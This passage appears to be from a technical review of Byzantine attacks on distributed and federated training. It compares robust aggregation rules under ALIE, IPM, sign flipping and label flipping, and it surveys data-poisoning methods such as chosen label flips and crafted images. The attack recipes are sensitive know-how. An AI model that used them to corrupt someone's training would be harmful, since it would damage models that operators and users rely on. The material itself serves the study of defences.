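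The rules with a proven resilience coefficient included the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a variant of Krum. With a momentum coefficient of β = 0.99, these rules reached about the same accuracy under all four attacks as in a run without an attack. Without momentum, they could fail, most visibly under ALIE. When 7 of the 15 MNIST workers were Byzantine, the rules needed β = 0.999 and more training steps.

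Two rules without such a coefficient performed worse. One of them, comparative gradient elimination, discards the f longest vectors and averages the rest. An IPM vector with ε = 0.1 is a tenth as long as the honest mean, so this rule keeps every false vector and discards honest ones. It still performed poorly on CIFAR-10 with momentum.

Without momentum, centred clipping did badly under ALIE. Raising the momentum coefficient β to 0.99 clearly reduced the damage from ALIE but made accuracy collapse under label flipping, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues had called rather weak. Farhadkhani and colleagues leave the cause of the collapse open. At β = 0.9, centred clipping did well against all four attacks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. An experimenter who tuned momentum against ALIE alone could therefore have chosen a setting that fails under label flipping, one of the simplest attacks in the literature.

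### Eight rules compared

In 2023, Li, Ngai and Voigt tested many aggregation rules under the same conditions. They used 20 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, to train a two-layer network on MNIST and a small transformer (a network built on attention) on CIFAR-10. They ran each attack both with workers sending a single gradient, as in most of the experiments above, and with workers taking 50 local steps and sending the total change.

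Of the eight rules, AutoGM is a geometric median that adjusts the weight of each worker. Clustering divides the workers into two groups according to the angles between their vectors and averages the larger group. ClippedClustering, the paper's own proposal, first shortens every vector longer than the median length seen so far, then applies Clustering. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with IID data and single gradients, where random guessing gives 10%.

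| Rule | No attack | Sign flipping | Label flipping | ALIE | IPM, ε = 0.5 | IPM, ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82.4 | 57.6 | 75.9 | 10.0 | 81.2 | 10.0 |
| Krum | 67.5 | 65.2 | 67.9 | 10.0 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| Geometric median | 63.3 | 65.3 | 66.5 | 26.2 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
| AutoGM | 66.2 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 10.0 | 42.7 | 66.7 |
| Median | 78.8 | 68.8 | 59.6 | 10.0 | 44.4 | 33.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.1 | 68.5 | 54.6 | 10.0 | 51.3 | 35.0 |
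| Centred clipping | 82.2 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 38.8 | 81.2 | 8.8 |
| Clustering | 81.8 | 61.9 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 10.0 |
| ClippedClustering | 81.6 | 77.9 | 79.2 | 10.0 | 80.3 | 81.3 |

ALIE is the most harmful attack for most of these rules, but it barely affects Clustering, which loses far more under sign flipping. It isn't obvious why ALIE severely harms ClippedClustering but not Clustering, since clipping does not change any angles. Of the two simple attacks, sign flipping is worse for the mean, and label flipping is worse for the median and the trimmed mean. Centred clipping does better under ALIE than under either simple attack. On MNIST, its results are nearly identical to those of the mean under most attacks, which suggests that its clipping radius was too large to have much effect there. A different radius might have changed its row in the table.

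With 50 local steps, the picture changes again.

| Rule | No attack | Sign flipping | Label flipping | ALIE | IPM, ε = 0.5 | IPM, ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80.2 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 10.0 |
| Geometric median | 72.9 | 10.0 | 73.7 | 76.0 | 49.8 | 69.8 |
| Median | 80.7 | 73.9 | 77.9 | 76.5 | 66.4 | 65.0 |
| ClippedClustering | 79.7 | 78.0 | 63.1 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 78.4 |

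Here sign flipping is the most harmful attack for the geometric median, label flipping for ClippedClustering, and IPM for the median. ALIE, which had reduced most rules to random guessing, now lowers accuracy by at most a few points. Li, Ngai and Voigt found that honest workers' updates point in nearly the same direction after many local steps on IID data. The updates therefore vary little, and ALIE's shift is small because it is a multiple of that variation. Sign flipping becomes stronger with more local steps because the attackers reverse every step, which makes their updates larger, as in the Blades benchmark.

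The dataset matters as much as the training method. On IID MNIST, ALIE barely affected any rule, even with single gradients, probably because the simple network's gradients vary less. On very uneven MNIST data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1), ALIE helped some rules. Krum's accuracy rose from 78.6% without an attack to 93.8% under ALIE, and the geometric median's rose from 57.6% to 93.7%. Both rules normally follow one or a few workers, which works poorly when each worker has only some of the digits. The ALIE attackers in effect averaged all the honest workers' updates, added a small shift and sent the result to the server.

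On equally uneven CIFAR-10 data, Krum and the median had 10% accuracy without an attack, so no attack could make them worse. The trimmed mean reached 81.0% without an attack and fell to 10.0% under every attack tried. These results don't show which attack is stronger. To compare attacks, an experimenter needs a setting in which the rule works without an attack and does not fail completely under every attack.

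### Newer studies

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that a rule's success depends on the attack. *FedSECA* (2025) proposes a method in which workers vote on the sign of each parameter's change. It compares this method with ten robust rules under seven attacks on three datasets, and finds that each existing rule fails in at least one test. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, a workshop paper from the same year, argues that researchers have put much more effort into new rules than into realistic attacks on uneven data, which may create a false sense of security. It adjusts existing attacks to such data instead of reusing settings that suit IID data.

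*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) treats flipping the local gradient updates and reversing the finished update as separate attacks. Its benchmark also includes attacks that keep malicious updates within the spread of honest ones and an attack tailored to median aggregation.

In their 2026 study, Li, Liu and Yi run all four attacks together on uneven data. The server uses the geometric median or the coordinate-wise median, and they also use nearest neighbour mixing. Their two proposed methods converge quickly under every attack. Byz-VR-MARINA, an older method, also learns quickly but fluctuates strongly under attack. One of the proposed methods keeps the variation among honest workers' messages low even after training has converged, which limits how large a shift ALIE can make. However, the main test is a logistic regression, and ALIE did little harm to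 simple models in the 2023 comparison.

Mouri and colleagues report that ALIE is ineffective in most cases once the server uses a defence. With 20% of workers Byzantine on MNIST, it cost the nine defended systems between 2 and 11 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 the losses varied much more:

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy lost under ALIE (points) |
|---|---|
| SignGuard | 4.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 6.6 |
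| Median | 18.8 |
| MultiKrum | 22.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 38.6 |
| FLAME | 62.2 |

ClippedClustering lost 6.6 points in this test and 71.6 in the 2023 test with single gradients. Both tests used the same dataset and an attack of the same name, but they used different networks, numbers of workers and fractions of attackers. Mouri and colleagues propose a rival attack, so they have an interest in showing that ALIE is weak, but their result agrees with the 2023 runs with local steps.

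No ranking of the four attacks therefore holds across rules, data and training methods. ALIE tends to be the most damaging when workers send single noisy gradients from a large network without momentum. Sign flipping becomes dangerous when attackers reverse many local steps. Label flipping is often the mildest, but it has done more damage than all the others against particular rules. The ranking of rules also varies. Peng and colleagues, who call label poisoning a weak but practical attack, found that plain averaging withstood it better than robust rules did on very uneven data.

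### What the simple attacks miss

In the tests on single gradients, ALIE reduced ClippedClustering to random guessing, although ClippedClustering withstood both versions of IPM and beat every other rule in the comparison under sign flipping and label flipping. It lost 3.6 points under sign flipping and 2.4 under label flipping, so a test with only those two attacks would have made it look like an excellent defence.

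A Byzantine worker can do several things that these simple attacks do not. Sign flippers and label flippers each send a vector with its own noise, so the aggregation rule is never tested against a group of identical vectors. Neither attacker adjusts its vector to the spread of the honest vectors, searches for the largest shift the rule will accept, or knows which rule the server uses.

Li, Ngai and Voigt designed an attack on their own rule, ClippedClustering. The attackers know all the honest vectors and choose one that points as far from the right direction as possible while staying in the largest cluster. With IID data and single gradients, the attack did little harm when 15% of workers ran it, but training became unstable above 25%. With uneven data, 15% made the loss grow without limit.

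The failure did not always show in the accuracy. In one MNIST run with uneven data, the loss reached 100,000, the highest value the paper's plots allow, while the model still classified 92% of the test images correctly. The attackers had distorted the model's probabilities without changing which class it ranked first.

Some recent papers still rely on a single simple attack. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) proposes a defence for banks and hospitals and tests it by having 5 of 20 clients negate and double their updates, which it calls a "standard, strong robustness test". On IID data with updates of equal length, plain averaging would still learn under this attack, with steps a quarter of the normal size. The server also trims at a rate of 30%, just above the attackers' true share of 25%, which an operator would not normally know.

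*Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports high accuracy on three datasets of small grayscale images under label flipping, even when 90% of the clients are malicious. No rule that uses only the clients' vectors can guarantee this when most clients are malicious. The result must therefore depend on specific conditions, such as how the labels were flipped or extra information on the server. For example, if malicious clients drew labels at random from all ten classes, the true label would still be the most common, so even plain averaging could in principle succeed.

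## How much harm can an attacker do by changing only the training data?

Standard label flipping does less damage than other changes to the training data can, because it flips every label by a fixed rule, even when a flip helps the model. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip in each round does more damage, and one who can also alter the inputs has ruined neural networks with 1% of the data. Attackers who can send any gradient are still stronger in most tests, because there may be no dataset that produces the exact gradient they want to send.

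### What each attacker can send

A logistic regression with parameters θ = (2, 0) and no intercept (a constant added to the score) gives the positive example x = (1, 0) a margin of 2. The honest gradient for this example is (−0.12, 0). The table shows what an attacker could send instead.

| What the attacker may choose | Vectors it can send |
|---|---|
| The vector itself | any vector |
| The input and the label | any vector whose first entry is at least −0.14 |
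| Only the label of this example | (−0.12, 0) or (0.88, 0) |

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi add a level between the last two rows for attackers who must use plausible inputs, such as valid images.

The limit of −0.14 comes from the formula for the gradient, −sσ(−m)x. Its dot product with θ is −mσ(−m), which is never below −0.28, the value at m = 1.28, so the average over examples can't be lower. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) derives this limit for logistic regression. A gradient g with a negative θ·g makes the model more confident in what it already predicts. Examples that agree with the model push only weakly in that direction because they have little loss left, while examples that contradict it can push arbitrarily hard in the opposite direction if inputs can be of any size. In least-squares regression, where a label can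 be any number, θ·g has no limit in either direction.

The same limit restricts where training can end. In the earlier one-parameter example, four honest workers held x = 1, and a label flipper with x = 10 pulled the parameter down to −0.13. Lu and colleagues' condition implies that no dataset could make it settle below −0.131, so the label flipper's attack was nearly the worst possible using data alone. A gradient attacker could hold the parameter at any value.

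### Reproducing a sign flip with altered data

A worker that may alter inputs can sometimes send exactly what a sign flipper would. Suppose it flips an example's label and multiplies the features by c. The new margin is −cm, so the gradient becomes s·cσ(cm)x. A sign flipper sends sσ(−m)x, and the two are equal when

cσ(cm) = σ(−m)

| Margin m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor c | 1 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.034 |

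At m = 2, plain label flipping gives a gradient 7.4 times too long, and shrinking the features to a fifth corrects this. (It takes a fifth and not 1/7.4 because the smaller example also has a smaller loss.)

The construction fails when the margin is below about −0.46, because the required vector is then beyond the limit of −0.28 and no training data can produce it. It also fails for a single example if the model has an intercept, because the intercept acts as a feature fixed at 1, which the attacker can't scale. The attacker has to rebuild the data every round because c depends on the current margin. An attacker that kept c = 0.2 while the margin grew from 2 to 4 would send a gradient nearly eight times as long as a sign flipper's.

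Labels alone can't reproduce the sign flip of a single example, except at m = 0. The attacker has only two labels to choose from, and these give the honest gradient and one that is eᵐ times as long in the opposite direction. Over many examples, however, it can mix the two. If it flips each label with probability q, its average gradient is

s(q − σ(−m))x

which equals the sign-flipped gradient when q = 2σ(−m). At m = 2, flipping a random 24% of the labels therefore has the same average effect as flipping the sign. On examples that the model classifies correctly, then, labels are powerful enough to match a sign flipper and even to exceed it.

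### Choosing which labels to flip

The earlier batch of two positive examples, (1, 0) and (−1, 1), shows how much the choice of labels matters. With θ = (2, 0), the model classifies the first correctly and the second wrongly.

| Labels flipped | Average gradient | Angle to the honest gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.38, −0.44) | 0° |
| First only | (0.88, −0.44) | 23° |
| Second only | (−0.12, 0.06) | 157° |
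| Both | (0.38, 0.06) | 58° |

A standard label flipper flips both labels and helps the training along. An attacker that flips only the second label nearly reverses it.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi give the attacker a rule for choosing which labels to flip. In each round, the attacker has access to the labels of a fraction k of the batch and may change at most a fraction b of those, so it flips at most a fraction kb of the batch's labels. It can't change images, add examples or alter the gradients directly. Let h be the gradient of the whole batch with correct labels. The attacker picks the labels that minimize the inner product of h with the poisoned gradient. If this inner product is negative, the server's step raises the honest loss, provided the step is small enough.

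For softmax regression the solution is simple. Let h_c be the part of h that belongs to the parameters of class c. Changing an example's label from the true class y to class c lowers the inner product in proportion to

(h_c − h_y)·x

The best false label is therefore the class with the largest h_c·x, the class whose score on this image an honest step would lower the most. The attacker computes this gain for every example it can reach and flips the labels of those with the largest positive gains until its budget runs out.

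El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other set of flips within the budget gives a smaller inner product. The proof assumes softmax regression and an attacker that knows the current model and the honest gradient. It also requires the server to use the mean, because each label's contribution then adds to the others and the attacker can consider examples one at a time. The proof covers only a single step. The most harmful flips now may leave the model in a position where later flips do less harm, and finding the worst sequence for a whole run would be far harder. An attacker without access to the model could train a substitute on its own data and choose labels for that, but El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi expect this to weaken the attack.

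In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with IID data, the chosen flips did substantially more damage than the same number of random flips. In the study's first version, flipping 5% of the labels in the ten-class tasks lowered test accuracy by 10 to 19%. The attack also worked on a small neural network, although the proof doesn't cover that case. The gain is proportional to the length of x, so if the inputs aren't scaled, a few bright images can dominate the ranking and shrink the advantage over random flips. The final version scales every image to length 1.

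For the same maximum number of flips, an attacker can do more harm by having more examples to choose from than by flipping a larger share of them. Suppose a batch has 1,000 examples with two possible labels, and the attacker's gains from flipping each label follow a normal distribution around zero. An attacker that has access to 50 examples and can flip them all finds only about 25 worth flipping. One that has access to 500 and can flip 50 picks the best tenth, and its total gain is more than four times as large. The standard label flipper has access only to its own data and flips nearly all of the labels without checking which flips do harm.

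El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also tested the chosen flips against two robust rules, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. Under both, the flips did nearly as much harm as ALIE. The ALIE runs used 100 workers with 16 examples each, and 5% to 45% of the workers were Byzantine. Each attacker sent the honest mean, shifted by three standard deviations in the direction opposite to its sign.

The result is strong evidence that the baseline is weak more because its labels are chosen crudely than because the attacker can change only labels. However, the comparison favours label flipping in two ways. First, the trimmed mean dropped only the top and bottom 10% of values, so when 15% or more of the workers were attackers and their values fell on one side, some of those values entered the average. A gradient attacker could then have sent a far longer vector than ALIE's. Second, the attacker may have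 access to the labels of many workers, which would leave too few fully honest workers for a rule that relies on an honest majority. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi give realistic cases of such access, including a compromised labelling tool and an employee of a data supplier who can edit only the label column.

### The equivalence theorem

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that data poisoning can achieve whatever a gradient attack can in one convex setting of personalised federated learning. Each user i trains a personal model θᵢ on their own data, and a penalty such as ½‖θ − θᵢ‖² keeps θᵢ close to a shared model θ. Users send the gradient of the penalty with respect to θ. For this example, that gradient is θ − θᵢ.

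The theorem assumes convex losses, a constant learning rate and one further property: a user who supplies enough data generated by some model ends up with a personal model close to it. Linear and logistic regression have this property. Then for any target model, the following are equivalent:

- One user can drive the shared model to the target with a gradient attack whose vectors settle down to a limit.
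- The same user can bring the shared model as close to the target as they like by supplying a dataset and following the protocol.

The proof converts the attack in two steps, shown here with a single parameter. Suppose four honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 1, and a fifth user wants the shared model to be 3. At θ = 3 each honest user sends 2, so the attacker must send −8. First, the attacker works out that a user following the protocol would send −8 if their personal model were 11. Second, the attacker makes up inputs, labels them with a model whose parameter is 11, and supplies enough of them for the personal model to settle at 11. The shared model becomes the average of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11, which is 3.

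The theorem's result differs from the logistic regression above, where no dataset could take the parameter below −0.131, because the theorem lets attackers gain influence by supplying more data. It defines a user's loss as a sum over their examples, so a user with more data can overpower the penalty, and the attacker may supply any amount. In ordinary distributed training, each worker sends an average, so a million bad examples count no more than a hundred. The theorem also compares only where training ends, so it does not cover attacks that keep changing or make training diverge.

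Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST with one attacker and ten honest users, each with 6,000 images. The attacker estimated the others' gradients from the last change in the shared model, then sent whatever would move that model towards one that labels every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack succeeded under the squared penalty but failed under the unsquared penalty ‖θ − θᵢ‖, which caps the length of each user's vector much as a geometric median does. The theorem holds for both penalties, so a good defence can leave the two equivalent attackers equally weak.

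The theorem does not cover deep networks, partly because many different parameter settings compute the same function, so the model that generated the data has no unique parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues apply their theory only to a network's last layer, with all earlier layers fixed. Even then, the attacker must find inputs that the earlier layers turn into the desired features.

### Gradient attacks turned into images

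Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, attack whole networks. In every round, their attacker works out the vector that a gradient attacker would send. It then adjusts the pixels of some images until their gradient is as close as possible to that vector, and adds the images to the training batch. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so an exact match may not exist.

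When a small convolutional network was trained with ordinary gradient descent and averaging, poisoned images imitating ALIE made three of four runs diverge, even though they were only 1% of each batch and all had valid pixel values. At the same level, images imitating a reversed gradient only slowed training slightly. With 5% poison, MultiKrum kept 91% of the images imitating ALIE, and the model's accuracy fell sharply. It kept almost none of the images imitating a reversed gradient.

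The images did much less harm when the model was trained with Adam, a common training method that rescales each parameter's step. The table gives the best validation accuracy in percent under averaging. The unattacked model reached 67.1%, and random guessing gives 10%.

| Attack | Vectors, 1% | Images, 1% | Vectors, 20% | Images, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed gradient | 10.0 | 66.4 | 10.0 | 61.2 |
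| Gradient at right angles to the honest one | 9.9 | 66.4 | 10.1 | 62.5 |
| ALIE | 10.2 | 66.3 | 10.2 | 62.1 |

The poisoned images mostly slowed training. The unattacked model peaked after 4 passes through the data, while the attacked model took 34 when 20% of the images were made to imitate a reversed gradient.

Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that data poisoning can be as severe as a gradient attack but succeeds less often. Their attacker is unusually capable for a data poisoner, since it knows the model's current parameters and makes new images every round. Tighter limits on the images weakened the attack, and it needed more poisoned data to defeat a vision transformer than to defeat the original network.

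### Training error and generalisation error

Theorists have found both a near-equivalence and a gap between the two kinds of attack, because they measured different errors. In their 2024 paper on the relevance of Byzantine-robust training to data poisoning, Farhadkhani and colleagues ask how far the final model's loss must remain above the lowest possible loss for the honest workers. They consider smooth losses for which the gradient is large whenever the loss is well above its minimum. This includes strongly convex losses and some others. Let ζ² again measure how far uneven data drive honest workers' gradients apart, and let μ measure how quickly the gradient grows with the excess loss. Then

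- under data poisoning, no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss below the order of δζ²/μ
- under arbitrary Byzantine behaviour, the trimmed mean with momentum achieves this order, as long as δ stays a fixed distance below one half.

In this sense, a server that defends against arbitrary vectors therefore does no worse than one that defends only against bad data. Like Peng and colleagues' lower bound, the proof of the lower limit relies on the fact that the server cannot distinguish poisoned workers from honest ones with unusual data. It does not require the attacker to send specially crafted vectors.

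Two errors of the same order can still differ greatly in practice. For 5 attackers among 25 workers, the trimmed mean's error is guaranteed to be at most 12ζ²/μ, while the construction in the proof forces an error of only about 0.06ζ²/μ. A gradient attack could therefore do nearly 200 times as much harm as data poisoning without contradicting the theorem.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider the case where a share q of each honest worker's data is bad. This adds a term of order qσ²/μ to the unavoidable error, where σ² is the variance of the gradients within a worker's data. When data differ greatly between workers, ζ² is usually much larger than σ², so poisoning all the data at ten of 100 workers can do more harm than poisoning 10% of the data at every worker.

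*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies the generalisation error instead, which is the difference between the loss on new examples and on the training examples. The paper bounds this error through stability, which is how much the trained model's loss on any example can change if someone replaces a single honest training example. The analysis focuses on SMEA, a rule that averages the n − f vectors that vary least among themselves.

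A rule that averages the two closest updates can become unstable when some of the data is poisoned. Suppose three workers, one of them poisoned, send 0, −1 and 0.99. The closest pair is 0 and 0.99, so the rule returns about 0.5. If one of the first worker's ten examples changes so that it sends −0.1, the closest pair becomes −0.1 and −1, and the average becomes −0.55, which reverses the direction of the step.

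Byzantine workers can do worse because they can react to what they see. In the proof, they watch the honest workers' messages and switch to a different attack if one particular example has changed. A data poisoner has to fix its dataset before training starts and can't set such a trap. For convex losses and f of at least n/3, Boudou and colleagues prove that the extra instability is of order

- f/(n − f) under the worst data poisoning
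- at least √(f/(n − 2f)) under the worst Byzantine attack.

With 15 workers, the ratio of the two is 2 at f = 5 and 3 at f = 7, ignoring constants, and it grows without limit as more workers join and f approaches n/2. The paper also constructs a case in which the generalisation errors differ by the same order. In a simulation with 15 workers, the Byzantine attack caused a larger generalisation error at every f from 1 to 7. Whether the gap below n/3 is more than a constant factor is still open.

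Boudou and colleagues explain why the two results are compatible. Training error depends on how well the server estimates the right direction in each step, and in the worst case poisoned data can distort this estimate as much as any vectors a Byzantine worker could send. Stability depends on how far two full training runs diverge when their data differ slightly. Gradients of real data limit this divergence because they can't change abruptly when the model changes slightly, but a Byzantine worker's vectors can change abruptly. The 2024 analysis also assumes that honest workers draw new examples in every round, while Boudou and colleagues assume a fixed training set.

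Their claim that the gap explains why experiments find Byzantine attacks more harmful than poisoning is less convincing. The experiments mostly report test accuracy, which also falls when the model fits its training data badly, and none of the standard attacks depends on a single honest example changing. In the comparisons of ALIE and label flipping, label flipping was sometimes more harmful.

### Poison fixed in advance

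Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to restrict Byzantine workers to attacks on the training data. Each worker would prove to the server that it computed its update from a dataset it committed to at the start, without revealing the data. This would prevent sign flipping, ALIE and IPM, but not label flipping, because a worker can commit to a dataset with wrong labels.

Such a commitment would also block the attacks of El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi and of Bouaziz and colleagues as tested, since both choose new labels or images in every round. An attacker would have to craft its poisoned data once, without observing training. Lu and colleagues compare the results of an earlier attack of this kind, which adds crafted examples equal to 3% of the MNIST training set, with the harm from directly changing the model's parameters by an amount at most as large as the original parameters.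 Under plain averaging, a single gradient attacker could also make such a change.

| Model | Accuracy lost to 3% crafted examples (points) | Accuracy lost to direct change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.8 | 70.9 |
| Neural network | 1.5 | 66.9 |
| Convolutional network | 1.1 | 86.2 |

For logistic regression, the crafted examples moved the parameters more than twice as far as the direct change did, but in a much less harmful direction. Part of the gap in harm may come from imperfect attacks, since the attacker must predict how the model will respond to retraining. But Lu and colleagues show that part of it is unavoidable for common classifiers. To produce a given harmful model, an attacker must poison a minimum share of the data, which follows from limits like the −0.28 for logistic regression. Lu and colleagues' own attack often produced the target model when the poisoned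 share was above this minimum.
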